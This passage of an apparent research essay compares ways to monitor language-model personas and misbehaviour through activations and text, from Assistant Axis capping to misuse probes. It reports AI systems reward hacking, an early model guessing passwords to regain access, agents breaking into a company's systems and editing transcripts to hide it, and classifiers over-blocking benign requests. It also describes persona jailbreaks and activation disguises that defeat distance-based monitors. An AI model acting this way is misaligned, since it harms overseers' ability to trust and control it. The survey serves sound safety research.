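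Another case study shows the same pattern within a single conversation. The user jailbroke Qwen by telling it to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice while its position was far from the default assistant. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, which brought Qwen's position back into the normal range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

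In both cases the researchers had told the model to play a role. They did not measure how often the therapy-like and philosophical conversations led to harmful answers, so the evidence that unprompted drift causes harm comes from a few case studies. A developer who wanted to use the axis in a companionship app, for instance, would need to know how often this happens.

### Activation capping and the normal range

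An alarm for leaving the normal range only works if harmless conversations mostly stay within it. The best evidence for such a range comes from activation capping, which Lu and colleagues designed to prevent drift. Despite the name, the method sets a minimum. At a given layer, it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading on it, and τ is the threshold. If the reading is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of the axis to bring the reading up to τ. Take v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), τ = 3 and h = (1, 2, 4). The reading is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, which is one short of the threshold, so the cap adds v once to give (1.8, 2.6, 4). The new reading is 3. The last entry is still 4, because capping leaves everything at right angles to the axis alone.

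To choose τ, the researchers collected readings from 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and the rest from models acting out roles or traits. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these readings and found that the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping one layer had little effect, so they capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

With these settings, harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where three of the five researchers work, gives a more cautious figure of roughly 50% in its summary. Performance held up on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions.

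These results suggest that a model can do a lot of useful work within its normal range, and that much harmful role-play takes place outside it. But none of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where users want the model to leave its default character. The researchers also chose the settings based on results on these same jailbreaks, so the reduction might be smaller on new attacks.

A threshold that suits capping may work poorly for alerts. The 25th percentile was close to the default assistant's average reading, so around half of its ordinary replies might fall below it. Capping can tolerate this because a reply just under the threshold gets only a small correction, but an alarm at the same level would go off constantly. A developer would have to set the alarm lower, though Lu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for any level.

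### Other languages and newer models

Some of the best independent support comes from Yoo and colleagues, who rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B using only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs, so the extraction seems reliable and takes fairly little compute. They also tested a jailbreak that asks the model to play a harmful character, with both the jailbreak and the harmful requests translated into nine languages. Steering towards the assistant reduced how often the model helped with those requests from 51% to 23%.

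However, the axis changes with the language. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains some of the gap, since two Swahili runs agreed at only 0.886, but probably not most of it. The English threshold doesn't suit other languages either, so a service with users around the world might need a separate axis and threshold for each language.

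Other researchers have used distance from the assistant for different purposes. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from 40 neutral prompts that could plausibly be addressed to an assistant or to a character such as Poppy, a talking dog. It uses the axis to measure how far steering with individual latents moves a model towards its other personas. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) examines whether personas recognise text as their own, and finds that the best statistical predictor for a persona depends on its distance from the assistant. Both results suggest that distance captures something real about how a model behaves, though neither shows that it predicts harm.

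It is less clear whether the results apply to the models people now use most. Lu and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and turned off Qwen's thinking mode. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, or use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Developers could run the same extraction on a mixture-of-experts model, since it also has a residual stream. With a reasoning model, they would have to decide whether to monitor the reasoning, the answer or both. The monitor could wrongly flag a model as out of character when its task requires it to reason at length about what a scammer might do.

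Follow-up work has not shown whether the Assistant Axis exists in mixture-of-experts models. Yoo and colleagues used the same three models as the original study. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) studies a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which sends each token to eight of its 256 experts plus one shared expert. But it examines a direction for agency rather than distance from the assistant, so it doesn't answer the question.

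### The angel and the demon

The main weakness of the approach is that an alarm based on distance would respond the same way to the angel and demon roles. The two are about equally far from the default assistant, but Lu and colleagues found that the demon was more likely to answer harmful questions. The angel's prompt, which Anthropic quotes, describes "a celestial guardian embodying pure benevolence".

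A better threshold can't separate the angel from the demon. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first being the position on the Assistant Axis. If the assistant is at (5, 0), the angel at (1, 3) and the demon at (1, −3), both characters have a reading of 1 on the axis. Both are also at a straight-line distance of √(4² + 3²) = 5 from the assistant. They differ only in the sign of the second number, which affects neither measure.

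Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the assistant persona makes it possible, but not certain, that a model will take on harmful traits. A reviewer could then use distance from the assistant to decide where to look, but would need another measurement to distinguish harmful personas from harmless ones. One candidate is the third principal component they found in Qwen, which has caregivers, counsellors and healers at one end and hackers, spies and saboteurs at the other. They didn't test it as an alarm, and it wouldn't transfer directly to Gemma, where the third component seems to separate solitary roles from sociable ones.

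## The case for watching combinations of traits

The angel and demon roles presumably differ on kindness and malice, so a persona profile of a dozen traits, including these two, can tell them apart even though distance from the default assistant can't. Watching the whole profile may also catch faults in how traits go together, where no single reading looks wrong. A combination monitor would learn which traits usually rise and fall together in ordinary conversations and raise an alert when a reply breaks the pattern. Nobody would have to list the bad characters in advance, and the alert could still name the traits involved.

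### What single readings leave out

The ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o did not all cause the same misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues tested this with a wider set of prompts covering several categories of bad behaviour. They recorded how often a model misbehaved in each category and called the result a misalignment profile. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas steering with the sarcasm/satire latent (#31) could make it state falsehoods.

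The fine-tuned models' profiles also varied with their training data. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved less in every category and were notably less likely to give incorrect answers. They were more likely than the others to mention a desire for control or to suggest violating someone's privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Subtly wrong training data led to fewer illegal recommendations and fewer absurd or satirical answers than obviously wrong data. Steering with a single latent did not reproduce any of these profiles.

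Each training set also produced its own pattern of activity across the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call a latent activation signature. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm/satire latent and the latent for sarcasm in fiction, #55. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement latent, #249. These differences partly matched the models' behaviour. Latent #55 had the most influence on how often a model gave absurd or satirical answers, and it was much more active in the models that gave more of them.

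A developer who watched only the toxic persona latent would know from its rise that something had gone wrong, but not whether to expect jokes about robbing banks or calm, plausible and incorrect advice about medicines. The incorrect advice is probably more dangerous, because users can recognise a joke. The signature across persona latents would help the developer tell the two apart.

However, these signatures come from comparing fine-tuned models, and nobody has shown that a single conversation would produce a signature clear enough to read. The comparison between latent #55 and satirical answers used only one training run per dataset. Wang and colleagues call the link between latents and specific behaviours suggestive and say that they have a limited understanding of it.

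Nghiem and colleagues provide more direct evidence that several readings work better than one. They compared their seven-trait monitor with simpler ones during fine-tuning. A monitor that used a single "evil" direction missed 3.7% of the dangerous model versions, about twice as many as the seven-trait monitor, and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones, compared with 2.0%. The additional traits therefore mainly prevented false alarms. A monitor that used only the main direction of change missed 18.9% of the dangerous versions. But the seven-trait monitor was trained on labelled examples to predict misaligned answers from changes in the traits. A monitor trained only on ordinary conversations can detect only whether a profile is rare.

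A statistical monitor has the advantage of not needing examples of the fault. Twelve traits form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and no developer could write a sensible rule for each of these or collect bad examples of them all. The monitor derives its rules from the reference set and applies them to combinations that nobody has considered.

### Building the profile

A developer would start by choosing the traits to watch, and a medical helpline would probably need a different list from a coding tool. One option is to draw on the inventory by Zeng and colleagues, which describes the high and low ends of 53 traits and gives 40 prompts for eliciting each one. Nineteen of the traits are general, including sycophancy, a tendency to make things up, and the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology. Of the rest, 17 are for clinical work, eight for teaching young children and nine for agents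 that carry out tasks.

The layer a monitor reads also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that the persona-related changes from bad fine-tuning were clearest in the middle layers they analysed. Features for prompt structure dominated the early layers, and features for output structure dominated the later ones. A monitor reading a late layer might therefore raise alerts about formatting, such as the use of bullet points.

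Adding traits lets the monitor detect more, but it also requires more estimates. For k traits, the monitor needs k averages, plus k(k + 1)/2 numbers describing how the traits vary, singly and in pairs. That makes 90 numbers for 12 traits and 1,484 for all 53, compared with about 8.4 million for a raw activation with 4,096 entries. One reason to prefer a persona profile to the full activation is that a developer can estimate the smaller set from a realistic number of conversations. Another is that the developer can explain an alert in words.

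The monitor then needs one profile per reply or per conversation. Averaging each trait over the tokens of a reply smooths out noise, but averaging over a whole conversation can hide a brief fault. If one reply out of 15 has a secrecy reading three standard deviations above normal and the others are average, the conversation's average rises by only 0.2 standard deviations. The monitor could instead score each reply separately and keep the highest score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) does this for AI agents that handle airline and retail customer service. But a long conversation has more chances to produce a high score. If one ordinary reply in a thousand crosses the threshold, about 1.5% of ordinary 15-reply conversations will contain one that does. A developer would have to account for conversation length when setting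 the threshold.

Finally, the monitor needs a large, clean reference set. If successful scams are already common in it, the monitor will treat them as normal. Naagarajan and Streif avoided this problem by building the reference from runs in which the agent succeeded at its task, which they could check from the final state of a database. This left 64 of 660 runs. Only Llama 3.1 succeeded often enough to supply a reference. An ordinary chat about a divorce has no database to check, so the monitor's operator would have to rely on sampling and human judgement.

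### Mahalanobis distance

The standard way to score a profile against a reference set is the Mahalanobis distance. In its squared form it is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the profile, μ is the list of average readings in the reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies and how each pair varies together. With one trait, D is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. With two traits that each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

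D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose that warm replies in some reference set also tend to be candid, with a correlation of 0.8. One reply scores +2 on both traits. Another scores +2 on warmth and −2 on candour. Each reading is two standard deviations from its average, so a monitor that checked the traits one at a time would treat the two replies as equally unusual. The joint scores are very different:

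- for (+2, +2), D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 ≈ 4.4
- for (+2, −2), D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40

The gap arises because the reference conversations vary much more in the direction where warmth and candour agree (variance 1.8) than in the direction where they differ (variance 0.2). The formula divides by the variance, so the same departure counts nine times as much in the second direction. Departures in low-variance directions do seem to be informative in practice. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a detector for misbehaviour in running models, reports that the most informative anomalies appear in dimensions that vary little on clean inputs.

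Because the score discounts traits that rise together, a reply at (+6, +6) scores 40, the same as one at (+2, −2). A reply at (+4, +4) scores only 17.8, so a developer would also want to keep separate limits on individual traits.

For an alert to be useful, the monitor has to report which traits caused it. In the example, a reply with warmth at +2 should have candour at about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The actual reading of −2 is 3.6 lower, or six standard deviations. Squaring and adding the deviations for warmth and candour gives the full score, 2² + 6² = 40. The alert could therefore read "much less candid than replies this warm usually are", which tells a reviewer what to look for. Because D² has no sign, an unusually kind reply and an unusually cruel one could get the same score, depending on the reference set, and a reviewer would need the breakdown to tell them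 apart.

Highly correlated traits need care because small differences between them can greatly increase D². Suppose one trait is half a standard deviation above its mean and the other is half a standard deviation below. D² would be 2.5 if their correlation were 0.8, but 50 if it were 0.99. A slightly wrong estimate of the correlation could then cause many false alarms. Persona features do overlap. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten latents were much more alike than those of random latents, though not identical. One remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one that has no correlations. The *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* detector uses a standard version, the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, when it combines scores from different layers.

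### Setting the threshold

If the reference profiles followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), we could calculate the threshold with a formula. With two traits, the share of ordinary replies scoring above any value d would be e^(−d/2), so about 11% would exceed 4.4 and one in 485 million would exceed 40.

Real readings usually have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so extreme values are more common. For example, a latent may be inactive on most replies and very active on a few. If the readings follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for heavy-tailed data, and have the same averages and covariance as before, about one in 780 ordinary replies scores above the threshold of 40. A service with a million replies a day would then expect about 1,300 alerts a day, while the Gaussian formula predicts one every 16 months.

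Setting the threshold from the reference conversations is safer. Naagarajan and Streif decide what share of good runs they are willing to flag, 10% in their main results, and set the threshold at the score that this share of trusted runs exceeds. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it takes a lot of data when the permitted share is small. Only ten of 10,000 held-out conversations would lie above a one-in-a-thousand threshold, and 64 conversations are too few to set one at all.

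### Other ways to score a profile

The simplest alternative ignores the correlations. It measures each trait in standard deviations from its average, squares the results and adds them up. This independence version gives both replies in the example a score of 8, so it can't detect a break in the usual correlation between warmth and candour. It can still detect when many traits are mildly unusual at once. For example, twenty unrelated traits at 1.5 standard deviations each give a total of 45, compared with an expected 20.

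Mahalanobis distance can also miss unusual combinations, because covariance describes traits only two at a time. Suppose four kinds of reply are equally common in a reference set: warm and urgent, warm and secretive, urgent and secretive, and none of these. If a trait counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, every trait is present half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. A reply that is warm, urgent and secretive has never occurred, yet it gets a D² of 3, the same as every ordinary reply. This matters because some faults, such as the confidence trick, require three traits together.

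The local outlier factor would catch this reply. For each new profile, the method finds the nearest profiles in the reference set and compares how crowded the space is around the new profile with how crowded it is around those neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score means the profile is isolated. In the example, the nearest ordinary replies are two units away from the new one, but they have neighbours with profiles identical to theirs. Because the comparison is local, the method also works for a service where coding replies are all much alike and role-play replies vary widely. However, the monitor must store and search the reference profiles, and a high score is harder to explain in terms of traits.

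A mixture model is a compromise between the two. It fits several Gaussian distributions to the reference set instead of one, so coding, counselling and fiction can each have their own averages and correlations.

Another approach counts the sparse autoencoder latents that are active in a new reply but were never active in the reference set. This needs no averages or correlations, and it would detect a character that had never appeared before. But it misses new combinations of familiar traits. If warmth, urgency and secrecy have all been active before, the confidence trick adds nothing to the count. With millions of latents and a modest reference set, a reply to a harmless question about falconry might add several.

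### The "quirky" language models

Three of the four scores have been tested on individual prompts; the mixture has not been tested in the form described here. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained a name from an "Alice" group, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if the name came from a "Bob" group. Bob is a limited persona, with little more than a name and a faulty rule, but the experiment does test whether a detector can identify when a model has changed character.

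The detectors learned only from easy questions with four Alice-type names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names from each group. A good detector had to treat the new Alice-type names and the harder questions as normal, and flag the Bob-type names. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version with only one name per group, probably because a detector could succeed by checking whether the word "Alice" was missing.

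The researchers report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows Llama's results on the tasks where it learned to behave differently as Bob, with scores combined across layers. The first two methods used raw activations, and the last two used sparse autoencoder latents.

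| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Local outlier factor | Independence version | Count of unseen latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

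On arithmetic, every method was close to perfect. On the other two tasks, none was much better than guessing, even though Llama had learned Bob's behaviour. A flaw in the populations task may have contributed, since the balance of true and false answers changed drastically between the easy and hard questions. But the local outlier factor reached 0.99 in Mistral despite the same change. On sentiment, which involves judging whether a text is positive or negative, the same method scored only 0.66 in Mistral.

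The four methods averaged between 0.73 and 0.76 on Llama across all ten tasks, including three where Llama had not learned to separate the two characters. Mistral's averages were higher, at 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.85 for the local outlier factor. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that these methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before high-stakes use.

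The choice of score mattered little. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for unseen latents. It mattered more whether the activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, since no score separated them when they overlapped.

The independence version did about as well as the full Mahalanobis distance. This counts somewhat against the argument for watching combinations, because ignoring correlations between features should have hurt performance if they carried much of the signal. But the comparison was imperfect, since one method used latents and the other used raw activations, and latents were available for fewer layers. A fair test would apply both methods to the same set of persona readings. The experiment also wasn't designed to produce anomalies that were ordinary on every reading and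 unusual only in combination, which is where the two methods should differ most.

Johnston and colleagues also gave some detectors access to the unlabelled test examples before scoring them. This resembles a service that reviews last month's traffic to improve gradually. The best of these detectors averaged 0.94 in Mistral and 0.79 in Llama. Catching a fault the first time it occurs, as a live alarm is meant to, was harder.

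### Later tests on model activations

Later tests used larger models and more realistic faults. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model, then tested them on requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.893 across the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 41% to 64% of the unsafe examples, depending on the model. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 91% to 96%.

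This is a respectable result for a detector trained without unsafe examples, and the probe's advantage might shrink on kinds of harm missing from its labels. A mixture model had an average AUROC of 0.903, slightly better than a single Gaussian, which fits the idea that there are several kinds of normal behavior. It helped most in gpt-oss-20b, where the AUROC rose from 0.843 to 0.925, but it did worse than the single Gaussian in Gemma 4 26B.

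Unfamiliar harmless text was a serious problem. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of it, the AUROC of one of their methods, which measures distance among selected latents, fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranked a harmless example as more suspicious than an unsafe one. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 in all six models. The adjustment needs little data, but it requires examples of harm, which the method was supposed to do without.

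A distance score can also supplement another monitor. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) trained a safety classifier on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure it had not seen. With a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar safe conversations, the classifier based on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis distance score raised this to 44.8%. Detection improved most for jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%, and rose from 37.1% to 47.7% for scheming conversations. The combined monitor still caught only 1.8% of insecure code and 2.7% of cases where the assistant lied about a missing or failed tool.

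The researchers looked at where these conversations lay in the activations of another model, Qwen2.5 32B. The familiar ones fell mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell along it too, so the distance score added little to what the classifier already measured. The score improved most on the classifier alone for failures that lay off the line, which supports the general case for measuring more than one direction. But the same sensitivity led the combined monitor to flag 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili examples to the reference set, that fell to 7.6%, with no loss in the average share of failures caught.

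Naagarajan and Streif's agent monitor comes closer to judging a model's work as it happens. It reads the activation just before each of the agent's steps and measures how far that activation is from those in trusted runs. Its AUROC for detecting failed runs was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length and 0.551 for a measure of how unusual the text was. Another language model, asked to judge whether each run had failed, scored 0.433. Using the full activation also worked better than using a single direction.

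That last comparison favours wide monitoring, but not monitoring combinations in particular, because it used the independence version of the score. Some of the signal came from length, and removing its effect lowered the AUROC to 0.679. The AUROC was 0.624 on failures that produced no tool error. Naagarajan and Streif warn that precision stays low when failures are rare, and recommend using the score to decide which runs people should review first.

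Distance may be the wrong measure if someone is trying to evade the monitor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that measures how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input, instead of how far its activations have moved. The method's AUROC was consistently above 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. It also worked in cases where attackers had disguised the activations well enough to defeat distance-based methods. The same disguise could also work against a persona profile computed from those activations.

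### No test on live traffic

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested an alarm for unusual persona combinations on live traffic. The later detectors described above measure whole activations or large sets of latents rather than a panel of named traits, and their test data come from benchmarks and simulated customers. The false-alarm rate of such an alarm in a real service is therefore unknown, as is the share of its alerts that would concern anything harmful.

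Several projects have built parts of such a monitor. Demir (2026) made an interactive browser for role profiles in Gemma 3 27B, using an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. The browser shows which latents go with roles such as the pirate, and how a conversation moves towards or away from the assistant role at each turn. It has no reference set of ordinary users and no threshold, so a person has to decide what looks odd.

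*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector that monitors the text of agents in production. Its intended users pay for access to a model through an API and can't see the activations. The detector checks for faults such as forgetting to verify work and inventing an earlier agreement with the user. *ContextEcho* also uses text, mapping persona drift with six linguistic measures of a model's answers. The main dimension of that map accounts for 35% of the variation, so even in text a single number leaves out most of the differences between answers.

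Lu and colleagues propose future work on using the Assistant Axis in real time and on connecting activations to fuller profiles of a persona's preferences, values and behavioural tendencies.

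## The case for monitors that do not use personas

A developer does not need to know which character a chatbot is playing in order to stop it from helping with a cyberattack. A persona monitor estimates traits from activations, then treats some traits or combinations as signs of trouble. The second step can lose a lot of information. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, for example, distance from the default assistant only moderately predicted harmful answers. A monitor trained to recognise the harmful act skips that step, and AI companies already run such monitors on live traffic.

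There is also a mathematical argument for the direct approach. A linear probe gives an activation x the score

σ(w · x + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. A persona reading is also a dot product with x, so a weighted sum of two readings reduces to a single dot product:

a₁(v₁ · x) + a₂(v₂ · x) = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) · x

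Here v₁ and v₂ are persona directions, and a₁ and a₂ are their weights. The right-hand side has the form of a linear probe. With enough labelled examples of the harm, the best probe should therefore do at least as well as the best weighted sum of persona readings. Persona readings could still do better when labels are scarce, because fitting ten weights takes less data than fitting 4,096, or when a new fault differs from those in the training data. The argument doesn't cover scores such as Mahalanobis distance, which multiply readings together.

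### A probe for weapons questions

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in detail, a linear probe trained to detect exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads activations that Claude computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. On a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model over the same text would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

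Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a reply while Claude is still writing it. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one share the same harmless opening, ordinary training would push the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so the opening had little effect on training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one stray score would not flag a reply.

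They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who try to break a model's safeguards. For a fair comparison, they set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost matched the larger, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

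Averaging the probe's score with the larger text classifier's worked much better than using either one alone. The probe's scores on the attacks correlated less with that classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe picked up different signals.

The final system uses the probe to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. The system cost about a fortieth as much as running a Haiku-sized classifier on everything. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, red-teamers found one serious weakness, but no method that got the model to answer all eight test questions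 in even half the detail of an unguarded model.

### Long prompts and Google's probes

A probe can still fail badly on text unlike its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because defenders and attackers may ask nearly the same question. The findings have informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The table compares a simple linear probe, an improved probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judging each prompt.

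| Type of error | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms on very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
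| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. These prompts included whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a 100-token attack would make up only about one in 9,000 of the tokens being averaged. Persona profiles averaged over all the tokens have the same weakness.

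The improved probe scores overlapping windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. Keeping the highest score can cause many false alarms. Another version of the linear probe, which used the peak of a running average, missed only 1.73% of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The improved probe flagged 11.48% of those conversations.

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack. By that standard, the improved probe did nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probes examine only users' prompts, so they can't detect a model that misbehaves in response to a harmless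 prompt. They also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Activation monitors in current products

Anthropic now uses the same two-stage design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a trained text classifier, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of misuse and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks by AI agents. It deliberately blocks some work that could serve either attack or defence, but security professionals can apply for an exemption.

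Later releases show that false alarms are hard to limit even when the developer has defined the harm and collected examples of it. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic expected its classifiers to keep blocking some benign or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution". Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company worked on the false-positive rate.

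Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. A block is fairly mild, since the user still gets an answer from a different Claude model.

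Anthropic could make these improvements because it had a definition of harm to check each block against. The operator of an alarm for unusual personas has no such definition and would first have to decide whether an odd but pleasant reply counts as a mistake.

### Reward hacking

Misuse probes mainly guard against users with bad intentions, whereas a persona monitor is also meant to catch problems in the model's own behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, applies probes to one such problem, reward hacking, in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). It tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the attempts. Examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

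The researchers found a direction in activation space that accompanies this behaviour by applying the difference-of-means method, described earlier for persona directions, to simple synthetic examples of code. To find out what the direction represented, they looked for the web text that activated it most. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described a machine-learning system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the images.

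Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the agent's written reasoning. It also reports that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. A developer could use them to pause a training run, or to find tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Using these probes is more direct than monitoring OpenAI's toxic persona latent, which accounted for only part of a reward-hacking model's bad behaviour.

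However, both example passages discuss cheating but aren't instances of it, so a coding agent might activate the same direction while helping a teacher write a program to detect plagiarism. High rates of reward hacking also make a probe's alerts look more reliable than they would be where hacking is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. Then 90% of its alerts are correct if half of all attempts involve hacking, but fewer than 1% are correct if only one attempt in a thousand does.

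The distinction between a behaviour probe and a persona feature is also not always clear. Goodfire links its signal to cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection, and a habit of doing all three could reasonably be called a trait. In practice, researchers can test a reward-hacking probe on attempts labelled by whether the model cheated, but nobody has comparable labels for "unusual persona".

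### Monitors that read only text

A text monitor can check what a model wrote or did without access to its activations, so it works on models that a company rents through an API and can stay in place when the developer changes the model. It can also catch misbehavior by a model whose persona seems normal. For example, Anthropic accidentally logged an early version of Opus 5 out of a service, and the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Those guesses would appear in an activity log regardless of the model's persona readings.

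Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked. In these cases the model was trying to finish users' tasks, and Anthropic found no sign that it had goals of its own.

Text monitors are expensive to run on everything a model writes, and models can hide evidence from them. Goodfire notes that one Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how to cheat on an evaluation. According to Goodfire, some of the agents tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

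Even developers who do care about personas can measure them from text. *ContextEcho* does this for coding agents without disturbing their work. At chosen points in a session, the researchers copy the conversation so far, ask the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then delete the copy. They also ask the question after filler text with the same length and number of turns. The judge rates both answers, and the drift is

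drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In the 1,242-turn session, the average drift was 0.72 points out of a possible 3. When asked for its favourite programming language, the model chose Python after the coding session, but after the filler it said it had no preferences.

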